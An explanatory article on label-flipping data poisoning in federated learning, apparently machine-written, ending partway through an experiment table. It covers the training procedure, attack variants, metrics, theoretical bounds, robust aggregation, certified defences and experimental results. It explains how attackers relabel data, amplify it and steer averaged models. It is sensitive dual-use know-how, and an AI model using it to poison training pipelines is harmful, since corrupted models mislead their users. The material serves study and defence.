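# Label-Flipping Attacks on Collaborative Training: Simplicity, Success Rates and Detection

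## How collaborative training works and how labels are flipped

Label flipping is an attack on machine learning in which someone attaches wrong labels to training examples so that the finished model makes mistakes. It is a form of data poisoning, a class of attacks that corrupt the training data but leave the learning software alone. The attack is particularly well suited to federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model and each keeps its data on its own device or premises. A hostile participant can relabel some of its own examples and then train exactly as instructed, and nobody else can inspect those examples. Researchers broadly agree that the attack takes very little skill. They disagree about how much harm it does and how easy it is to detect, partly because they assume very different numbers of attackers and measure harm differently.

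### One round of training

Federated learning began at Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a way to train models on the photos and text on people's phones without copying them to a data centre. Each participating device is called a client, and a central server coordinates the training. Many of the tasks the paper considers need no human labeller because users' behaviour supplies the labels. The next word someone types is the right answer for a model that predicts the next word, and sharing or deleting a photo in effect labels it. The client therefore holds both the inputs and the labels, and the server receives neither.

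Training runs in rounds, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide into five steps:

1. Selection. The server picks some of the clients that are available, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Broadcast. These clients download the current shared model and the training program.
3. Local training. Each client adjusts the model on its own examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out how the error depends on each parameter of the model, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
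4. Upload and aggregation. Each client sends back its update, the change that local training made to the parameters, and the server combines the updates.
5. Model update. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The server's method of combining updates is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which averages the clients' models and weights each by its number of training examples:

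$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. Three clients with 100, 100 and 800 examples contribute 10%, 10% and 80% of the new model. A client with more data has more influence, and the server cannot look at the data to count the examples itself. Researchers have since designed other rules, called robust aggregation, that limit the influence of unusual updates. But when Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Back to the Drawing Board*, they found that plain averaging was the only rule in practical use.

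McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks produces a good model. They used two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on the second case, since all clients in a round start from the same shared model.

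### Phones and institutions

There are two main types of federated system. In cross-device systems, such as those behind Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri, the clients are phones or other personal devices. In cross-silo systems, the clients are organisations that want a joint model but cannot pool their records, such as hospitals or drug companies. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) says these systems usually have no more than a hundred clients. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues, except for the number of cross-silo clients in one round, which follows Shejwalkar and colleagues.

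| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | All of them |
| How often a client takes part | Probably once per model | Potentially every round |
| Identity of clients | Server cannot address them individually | Known to the server |

The difference matters a lot to an attacker. Suppose someone controls one phone in every thousand and the server picks 50 phones at random for each round. Only about one round in twenty will include a malicious phone, and it will usually be the only one among the 50. A dishonest hospital in a group of ten takes part in every round, with roughly a tenth of the weight if the hospitals hold similar amounts of data, but its partners know who it is and have a contract with it.

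Clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples resemble a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues expected phone data to be non-IID, because each phone's data reflect one person's habits. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) considers a range of cases. At one end, every client holds all the classes in similar proportions. In the mild non-IID case the proportions differ, and in the extreme case each client holds a single class.

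Few standard test collections are already divided among clients, so researchers usually have to split them artificially, as Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. Some researchers give each client only two of the ten handwritten digits. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is more realistic because it groups the characters by writer.

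### The attack as a procedure

Jebreel and colleagues define label flipping as a short algorithm. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class. Each malicious client then changes the label of every source-class example in its training data to the target class, leaving the inputs and all other labels unchanged. It then trains with the model, loss function, optimiser and settings that the server sent, and returns the result as an honest client would.

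*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. In one attack, the malicious clients relabel all their airplane pictures as birds to try to make the shared model classify airplanes as birds.

Wrong labels affect the shared model through the gradient, which determines the direction in which each parameter moves. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has one output per class and converts them into probabilities. For the usual loss function, cross-entropy, Jebreel and colleagues derive the gradient at the output for class $i$ as $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to that class and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient.

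Suppose the model gives a picture of an airplane probabilities of 0.7 for airplane and 0.2 for bird. With the honest label, the gradients are −0.3 for the airplane output and +0.2 for the bird output, so training raises the first and lowers the second. With the label flipped to bird, the gradients are +0.7 and −0.8, so training moves both outputs in the opposite direction and by a larger amount. These opposing changes partly cancel when the server averages the updates. As the shared model gets better at recognizing airplanes, the honest correction on such a picture shrinks and the flipped one grows.

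The usual threat model, which lists what an attacker can know and do, gives the attacker limited power. Tolpegin and colleagues assume an honest server and a fixed percentage of malicious clients, which the attacker may have added to the system, hacked or bribed. These clients can change their own training data but not other clients' data, the training code or the aggregation. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify this attacker as nobox and offline, meaning that it has no access to the model's architecture, parameters or outputs and relabels data only once, before training starts. An attacker who breaks into the client software and edits the update itself has much more freedom, and researchers treat that separately as model poisoning. Label flipping causes errors on ordinary inputs, unlike a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

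Most studies measure the size of an attack by the malicious fraction, the share of all clients that the attacker controls. The shared model, however, depends on the relabelled share, the fraction of source-class examples across all clients that carry the wrong label. With IID data the two figures match, so 10 attackers among 100 clients relabel about a tenth of the airplanes. But if only 20 clients have airplanes, in equal numbers, and all 10 attackers are among them, half of all the airplanes are labelled "bird" even though the malicious fraction is still 10%. Attackers whose clients have no airplanes add nothing to the relabelled share.

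Except in the extreme non-IID case, Jebreel and colleagues' threat model limits attackers to at most half of the clients that hold the source class, whatever their share of all clients.

### Kinds of flip

Relabeling airplanes as birds is a targeted flip, with one source class and one target class. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), contrasts it with random flipping, in which the attacker wants to make the model worse without aiming for a particular confusion.

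Shejwalkar and colleagues, who also study attacks on the whole model, use two more systematic rules. One of them, the static flip, comes from earlier work by Fang and colleagues. For an even number $C$ of classes, numbered from 0, it changes label $y$ to $C - 1 - y$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, airplanes (class 0) are labeled as trucks (class 9) and trucks as airplanes. The other four pairs are swapped in the same way, so no class keeps its correct label on a malicious client.

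The dynamic flip chooses a new label for each example instead of using fixed pairs. The attacker first trains a stand-in for the shared model on whatever honest data the malicious clients have, then gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. Whether the fixed or dynamic flip did more damage depended on the dataset, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reported the stronger of the two where appropriate. The dynamic flip is less simple because it requires a second model, and it works best when that model has the same architecture as the shared one. On FEMNIST, its effect shrank when the attacker had to guess the architecture. In their strongest tests, the same researchers also pooled the data of all malicious clients and added noisy copies of the inputs, so that each malicious client trained on far more mislabelled data than it would naturally have.

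### Why it takes so little

The basic flip needs none of that. The attacker changes the labels in one pass through a list, and the official training program then trains on them as usual. Jebreel and colleagues note that the client can do the relabelling before training begins, with almost no computation. Tolpegin and colleagues add that the attacker need not know the overall distribution of the data, the architecture or the loss function, and need not tamper with the software on the device.

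Sometimes the label is also the only thing an attacker can change. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives the example of workers who label a fixed set of images from a fixed list of options. They can't change the images, but they can choose the wrong labels.

A label-flipping attack on a spam filter that learns from its users may not require a program. A user who marks a junk message as legitimate has flipped its label from "spam" to "not spam". Bursztein (2018), Google's anti-abuse lead at the time, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported masses of spam as legitimate. The article counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could see those reports, but if a federated filter learned from the same clicks, the reports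 would stay on the users' phones and only the updates would reach the server.

Flipping labels takes little effort per client, but an attacker who needs a tenth of all clients must still own, infect or bribe that many. Using label flipping does not make it easier to gain control of those clients.

### Attacks on centrally trained classifiers

Label flipping is older than federated learning. *BadLabel* (2023) traces it to spam filtering in 2010, when Barreno and colleagues deliberately labeled legitimate emails as spam. The next targets were support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin on either side. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an adversary can subvert such a classifier by manipulating training labels, and proposed a correction to make it more robust.

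A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, asked which labels an attacker should flip when the number of flips is limited. Finding the exact answer is impractical even for small datasets. Choosing the best 20 labels among 300 means comparing about 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and the researchers stopped their exhaustive search after a month. Their shortcut looks for examples whose flipped labels fit very poorly with the original classifier but fit well with the classifier that results from the attack. It took about three seconds on 300 examples.

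They first tested it on 100 artificial training examples, flipping the labels of 20. Random flips hardly changed the classifier's error. Chosen flips raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. On many of ten real datasets, chosen flips of 10% of the training labels reduced the accuracy of one common type of support vector machine to the level of guessing.

Those figures depend on an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system and the training data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in a longer treatment of the subject, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, and it suits a study of the worst case.

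A malicious client in federated learning sees only its own examples, so it cannot work out which flips would do the most damage across the whole training set. Tolpegin and colleagues therefore rule out attacks of that type. Older defences, which search the training data for suspicious examples and delete them, are also impossible, because the server receives only updates. The client can still follow a crude fixed rule, relabelling examples of a source class as a target class, and the server cannot check the labels. The effect of this source-to-target flip should not simply match either result from 2012. It is less harmful than an optimised choice of labels, but its errors all push the model in one direction, which random errors do not.

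### Measuring the damage

How harmful a given attack looks depends heavily on the yardstick. Four are common:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly.
- Source-class recall is the share of source-class test examples that it still classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of source-class test examples that it assigns to the target class, though some studies define it more loosely.
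- Attack impact, in Shejwalkar and colleagues' usage, is the highest overall accuracy the model reaches in any round without the attack, minus the highest it reaches with the attack.

In an invented example, a test set has ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, and a model trained without any attack gets 800 right in every class. It mistakes 50 of the airplanes for birds. After an attack, it gets only 700 airplanes right and mistakes 140 for birds, but its results for the other nine classes don't change.

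| | Without attack | With attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-class recall | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 14% | +9 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 79% | −1 |

The attack impact is 1 point (assuming these are the model's best rounds), although the model now misses 100 more airplanes in every thousand. The impact is small because overall accuracy is the average of all the classes' recalls, weighted by how common each class is in the test set. With 100 equally common classes, the same 10-point loss in one class would lower accuracy by 0.1 points. If 2% of a fraud detector's test data were fraud, its recall on fraud could fall from 100% to 50% and overall accuracy would drop by only 1 point.

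Real attacks can be slightly harder still to detect from overall accuracy, because recall for the target class may rise. When Tolpegin and colleagues made 10% of clients relabel airplanes as birds, recall fell by 6.28 points for airplanes and rose by 1.58 points for birds, presumably because the model had become more likely to predict "bird". The changes in the other eight classes added up to only 0.34 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about half a point, which few operators would notice without checking each class separately.

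A different weakness of ASR is that it can be above zero even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with no attackers present, and it misclassified 16 of 1,000 test airplanes as birds and 200 of 1,000 test dogs as cats. A reported ASR of 20% would therefore show a serious effect for airplanes and birds, but no effect for dogs and cats.

Source-class recall, compared with that of the unattacked model, is the most informative single metric for a flip aimed at one class. Overall accuracy is the natural choice for static or dynamic flips that affect every class, where ASR has no single target class to refer to. A small attack impact in a study of all-class flips is therefore consistent with a large loss of recall in a study of single-class flips.

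Results also depend on when the model is measured. Tolpegin and colleagues evaluate it after the last round, and they found that its recall on the source class fluctuates with the number of malicious clients in the most recent rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best round of the whole run. A model whose performance varies from round to round will look worse by the first method than by the second.

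## Theory: how far wrong labels can move a shared model

An attacker who flips labels controls one term in the calculation of an update, and that term has a maximum size, whereas an attacker who rewrites the update itself has no such limit. Even small effects can change predictions, however, if enough flipped labels in one class shift the model in the same direction.

### The pull of one wrong label

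The earlier formula for the gradient at each output, $p_i - y_i$, follows from the way the softmax function turns the last layer's scores $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the labelled class, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which equals $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$. The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the second term subtracts 1 when $i$ is the labelled class. For all classes together, the gradient is therefore

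$$g = p - e_y$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$, the one-hot label, is the list of the values $y_i$. Its squared length is

$$\|p - e_y\|^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i^2 \;\le\; 2(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; 2$$

The first inequality holds because the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p_y)^2$. The gradient's length therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, whatever the label. It reaches that value only when the model gives all its probability to one class and the label is a different class.

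In the earlier example, the model gave a picture of an airplane probabilities of 0.7 for airplane and 0.2 for bird. If a third class has the remaining 0.1, the gradient has a length of 0.37 with the correct label and 1.07 with the label "bird". The wrong label makes the gradient almost three times as long, but that length is already three quarters of the maximum.

The label affects the rest of the network only through this vector. Training multiplies it by quantities that depend on the input and the current parameters, which a label flipper does not change. In the simplest case, softmax regression with one layer of weights, the length of the full gradient is the length of $g$ times the length of the input. If no input is longer than $B$ and attackers control a fraction $\delta$ of equally weighted clients, switching their labels from right to wrong changes the average gradient by at most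 $\sqrt{2}\,\delta B$ in one step. Deeper networks have no such simple bound, and clients usually take several steps before they report back, so a malicious client's model can drift further from the honest ones.

An attacker who can send any update, not just one computed from wrong labels, needs only one client to control a plain average. If 100 clients have equal weight and one wants the average to equal some vector $v$, it can send $100v$ minus the sum of the other 99 updates, which it has to know or estimate. Researchers call clients that may send anything Byzantine. Robust aggregation limits the harm these clients can do, but they can still do more than data poisoners. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, for some data, Byzantine clients can cause a strictly larger generalisation error (the gap between performance on training data and on new data)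 than the worst data poisoning attack.

### When the wrong label wins

We can derive how many labels an attacker must flip to change a prediction. Some inputs are ambiguous. For example, of all the blurred pictures that look a certain way, 80% might show airplanes and 20% birds. Let $s$ be the probability that such an input truly belongs to the source class and $t$ the probability that it belongs to the target class. If attackers relabel a share $q$ of all source-class examples as the target class, such inputs carry the source label with probability $s(1-q)$ and the target label with probability $t + sq$ in the pooled data of all clients.

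Averaged over these labels, the output gradient is $p - r$, where $r$ is the list of label probabilities. It vanishes when $p = r$, so a fully trained model reproduces the label frequencies, wrong labels included. The model predicts the target class when

$$t + sq > s(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{t}{s}\right)$$

The threshold is 0.5 for an unmistakable airplane ($s = 1$, $t = 0$), 0.375 for the blurred pictures ($s = 0.8$, $t = 0.2$) and 0.09 for a near tie ($s = 0.55$, $t = 0.45$). Relabelling a tenth of the airplanes should therefore change the prediction only for pictures that were almost as likely to be birds as airplanes. All else being equal, the attack should work better on classes that the model already confuses, such as dogs and cats.

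The threshold applies to the share of images that are relabelled. If 10 attackers among 100 clients held half of all the airplane images and relabelled them, the true and false labels would be tied even for images that are unmistakably airplanes.

The derivation makes several assumptions:

- Training runs to completion on the pooled data, and the server uses a plain weighted average.
- The model is flexible enough, and has enough data, to match the label frequencies for each kind of input.
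- The flipped examples are a random share of the source class, so $q$ is the same for clear and blurred pictures.
- The model predicts the most probable class, and no third class comes out ahead.

Real systems depart from all of these assumptions to some extent. Large networks can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over similar examples, and clients that take many local steps on very different data do not exactly reproduce pooled training. The last assumption often fails in fraud detection, where a bank might flag every payment whose estimated probability of fraud exceeds 0.2. For a payment with a true probability of 0.8 to go unflagged, attackers would have to relabel more than 75% of the fraud as legitimate, compared with more than 37.5% if the bank chose the most probable class.

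### Attackers in a single round

Random selection makes the attackers' share vary from round to round. If 5 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 5 clients at random, about 58% of the possible groups (1,221,759 of 2,118,760) contain no attacker.

| Attackers among the 5 clients | Share of rounds | Relabelled share in that round (IID data) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 35.2% | 20% |
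| 2 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 3 or more | 0.5% | 60% or more |

About 58% of rounds include no attackers, and attackers have a majority in about 0.5%. Their average share over many rounds is still 10%, because random selection concentrates their weight in some rounds without reducing the total. In a round with three attackers, the labels for airplanes favour "bird" even for unmistakable pictures, but one round moves the model only part of the way and later rounds pull it back. A run of 200 rounds has a 62% chance of at least one round in which attackers have a majority, and such a round matters most near the end.

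The share of malicious clients varies less from round to round when the server draws more clients per round. If it draws 100 clients from a pool of 1,000 that includes 100 malicious ones, almost every round contains some attackers, and a malicious majority is practically impossible.

### Rules that limit unusual updates

Robust aggregation rules were built for Byzantine clients, whose updates can be arbitrarily large. Three of them recur in the theory of label flipping:

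- Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. If the server expects up to $f$ attackers, it discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.
- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, such as an estimate of the honest average. It shortens every update that lies further away than a set distance, then averages.
- FABA averages all the updates and discards the one farthest from that average. It repeats this $f$ times and averages what remains.

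Two other common rules are the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, and Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its nearest neighbours.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for some parameter and a Byzantine client sends −6. The plain mean is −0.4, which has the wrong sign. Trimmed mean with $f = 1$ gives 0.93 and FABA gives 1.0. Centred clipping gives 0.9 if the reference point is 1.0 and the distance limit is 0.5.

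The same rules can do harm without any attack when honest clients differ a lot. For example, ten honest clients might each hold images of a different digit and start from a new model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. One parameter raises or lowers the score for "7" on all images. The update from the client with the sevens raises it by 0.9, and the other nine updates lower it by 0.1 each. The plain mean is zero, which is right for balanced data. Trimmed mean with $f = 1$ throws out the 0.9 and one of the others, and lowers the parameter by 0.1. It also trims the updates to the weights that connect pixels to the score for "7", so it discards most of the evidence about what a seven looks like.

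### Plain averaging against wrong labels

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this trade-off in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They consider a server and a set of clients, where a fraction $\delta$ of the clients hold wrong labels of any kind and in any proportion. All clients have the same number of examples, take part in every step and follow the training procedure.

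The theory uses two distances from the average honest gradient. The first, $\xi$, is the greatest distance of any honest client's gradient and measures the heterogeneity of the honest clients. The second, $A$, is the greatest distance of any poisoned client's gradient. The central assumption, which Peng and colleagues call bounded disturbance, is that $A$ is finite, which does not hold for Byzantine clients.

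For softmax regression they prove it. One example with input $a$ contributes $(p_k - y_k)\,a$ to the gradient for class $k$, and the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label. If inputs have no negative entries, as with pixel brightness, a client's gradient for one class can't be longer than its average input. Over $K$ classes the whole gradient is at most $\sqrt{K}$ times that length. This holds for poisoned and honest clients alike, so the distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average satisfies

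$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,M$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest average input of any client.

The same argument limits $\xi$. Peng and colleagues also show that when each of $R$ honest clients holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is at least $(1 - 1/R)(1 - 1/K)$ times the longest average input among them. If the inputs of honest and poisoned clients are about equally large, $A$ is therefore at most a constant multiple of $\xi$. The constant can be well above 1, since with nine honest clients and ten classes $A$ can be as large as 6.3$M$ under the two formulas while $\xi$ is as small as 0.8$M$. In the researchers' experiments with very heterogeneous data, however, $A$ and $\xi$ were close.

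In the theorems, error is the average squared length of the honest clients' gradient during training. That gradient is zero when the honest data would no longer change the model. Part of the error shrinks as training continues, and the rest remains. For the plain mean, the remaining part is of order $\delta^2 A^2$. For a robust rule, it is of order $\rho^2 \xi^2$, where $\rho$ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest average, as a multiple of the largest deviation of any honest client from that average.

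The table gives the lasting error when $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$. The figures are multiples of $\xi^2$ and leave out constant factors.

| Rule | Order of the bound | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.3$ | $\delta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 | 4 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.02 | 9 | No bound |
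| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lower limit for any practical rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The plain mean matches the lower limit at every malicious fraction $\delta$. The bounds for trimmed mean and FABA match it only when $\delta$ is small. They grow without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1/2 for trimmed mean and 1/3 for FABA.

The lower limit exists because the server does not know who is honest. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and eight clients send 0 while two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0. If the attackers are two of those who sent 0, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer and must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. This limit would not apply if the server could identify honest clients using its own trusted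 data.

These results favor averaging only when honest clients hold heterogeneous data. When their data are similar, $\xi$ and the lasting error of a robust rule are both close to zero, while the plain mean keeps its error of order $\delta^2 A^2$. Outside softmax regression, the evidence that $A$ is bounded comes from measurements of small neural networks.

The table also makes the comparison between rules look more exact than it is. The simplified bound for trimmed mean omits a factor in the full bound on $\rho$, the square root of the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. However, the error can stay finite even when the bound goes to infinity. If attackers are a minority and the server trims enough values, every value that trimmed mean keeps lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so its output for each parameter does too, even when $\delta$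 is just below one half.

The theorems also do not cover accuracy on the attacked class, which is what an attacker who relabels airplanes as birds cares about. The gradient averaged over all the data can be small even when the model has lost much of its recall on one rare class.

They also leave out random client selection and multiple local steps per round, both standard in FedAvg. Random selection matters especially for the robust rules. In the example with 5 attackers among 50 clients, only 10% of all clients are malicious, but the malicious fraction among the selected clients exceeds FABA's limit of one third in 7% of rounds.

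*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks without a server, where each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours. Here too, the poisoned fraction can be larger locally than overall. If one participant in ten is poisoned, an honest participant with that one among its two neighbours combines three models, counting its own, and one of the three is poisoned. The error of robust rules depends on these local fractions and on how the honest participants are connected, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on neither. The mean can therefore do better when data are heterogeneous and the network is sparse.

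### Random and malicious errors in labels

The theory of learning from wrong labels is much older than federated learning. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a teacher who gets each yes-or-no label wrong independently with probability $\eta$, which is below one half. They showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples still works. A candidate rule that is truly wrong on a share $d$ of inputs disagrees with a noisy label with probability

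$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate $\eta$, the fraction of labels that are wrong. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $d$ of inputs disagrees more often, by a margin of $d(1-2\eta)$. If a rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, the margin is 10 points with clean labels and 2 points when 40% of labels are wrong. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the learner needs about 25 times as many in the second case. When half the labels are wrong, the margin is zero and the labels carry no information. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, but Angluin and Laird gave an efficient method for one important family of logical formulas.

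Random errors change labels in both directions, whereas a source-to-target flip changes them in only one. If errors relabel airplanes as birds and birds as airplanes at the same rate, "airplane" remains the most common label for the blurred pictures from the earlier derivation until that rate reaches 50%. One-way flips change the prediction at 37.5%. Tolerance of random errors is therefore a poor guide to tolerance of a targeted flip, at least for ambiguous inputs.

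Malicious errors are much harder to withstand. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an adversary has a fixed probability of replacing each example with any input and label it chooses. For almost any learning problem, guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon$ requires a malicious error rate below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Kearns and Li give the example that 90% accuracy requires a malicious error rate below about 10%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this limit holds for any number of examples, and that the number required rises steeply as the error rate approaches the limit.

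The proof uses the same idea as the example with ten clients. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on some rare inputs, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. The adversary uses all its errors on false examples of those inputs, so that they appear as often as the genuine ones. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

A label flipper can only relabel the examples it holds, so it can't add examples of a rare input, but it may already hold many of them. If fraud makes up 2% of all examples and attackers hold half of it, they can relabel their half by changing only 1% of all labels. That is enough to bring even clear cases of fraud to the threshold of one half. The model could then miss most fraud even though the overall share of wrong labels looks harmless.

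In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how much an adversary gains from choosing which examples to corrupt. In the malicious model, chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt. In the "nasty" model, the adversary sees the whole dataset first and picks them. The two models are essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution of inputs. But when the distribution is fixed and known, the error rates they can tolerate under the two models can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Federated label flipping fits neither model exactly, because the attackers see only their own data, change only labels, and may hold data that is far from a random sample of the whole.

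### Guarantees for a given number of flips

Limits of this kind apply to a model's predictions as a whole. A robustness certificate guarantees that a single prediction would have been the same if an adversary had changed any set of up to $r$ training labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such certificates by adding label noise on purpose. Imagine training a two-class classifier many times, each time after flipping every label at random with probability $u$, and letting the resulting classifiers vote. If a share $v$ of them backs the winning class, the prediction is safe against

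$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(4v(1-v))}{2(1-2u)\log\frac{u}{1-u}} \right\rfloor$$

flips. With 30% noise, a vote of 99% guarantees the prediction against 4 flips and a vote of 99.9% against 8. An exact calculation certifies about twice as many. More noise makes a given vote worth more flips, but it also makes the vote closer.

Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier on top of fixed features that do not depend on the labels. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a limit on the vote directly. They tested this on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99% of test pictures with 23 or fewer well-chosen flips. With it, 81.3% of test pictures were correctly classified and certified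 against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test pictures against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

That is far below the threshold of one half derived earlier, mainly because the certificate allows for an adversary who knows the whole training set and can pick the worst labels for each test picture separately. The certificate also gives only a minimum, so the number of flips actually needed may be higher.

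A second method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A single flipped label can affect only one classifier, so a lead of 300 votes is guaranteed to survive 149 flips. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, point out that this guarantee assumes one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. They calculate exactly, and in reasonable time, how many flips each classifier needs, for an idealised neural network with infinitely wide layers. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test picture than the older method with 1,000 parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) provides certificates for networks that classify linked items,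 such as papers that cite one another, and its label-flip certificate works on large graphs.

None of these certificates applies directly to federated learning. They count individual labels in a dataset that the defender holds, whereas one malicious client can flip thousands of labels that the server never receives. The voting method could be adapted by having the server divide the clients into fixed groups and train a separate model with each. One malicious client can then change at most one vote, however many labels it flips, but each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

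## Experiments with small groups of clients

Experiments with groups of two to fifty clients fit the simple theory only loosely. In that theory, flipped labels change the prediction for a clear example only when attackers have relabelled more than half of its class. In one experiment, accuracy on a class collapsed with 40% of its examples relabelled, while in another, accuracy on a class stayed mostly intact with 64% relabelled.

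### Fifty clients training from scratch

The oldest of these experiments are those of Tolpegin and colleagues (2020), who used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided the training pictures at random among 50 clients, so each client in the CIFAR-10 runs had 1,000 pictures, roughly 100 per class. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each of them trained for one pass through its own data, and the server took a plain average of their models. The researchers varied the number of malicious clients from one (2%) to 25 (50%). They ran each setting ten times with newly chosen attackers and averaged the results. Because the data were IID, the relabelled share was about the same as the malicious fraction.

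They chose six pairs of classes, some that the unattacked model often confused and some that it rarely confused. The first column of figures shows how many of the 1,000 source-class pictures the unattacked model assigned to the target class. The other columns show how many percentage points source-class recall fell for each malicious fraction.

| Source → target | Confused without attack | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
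|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trousers → dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

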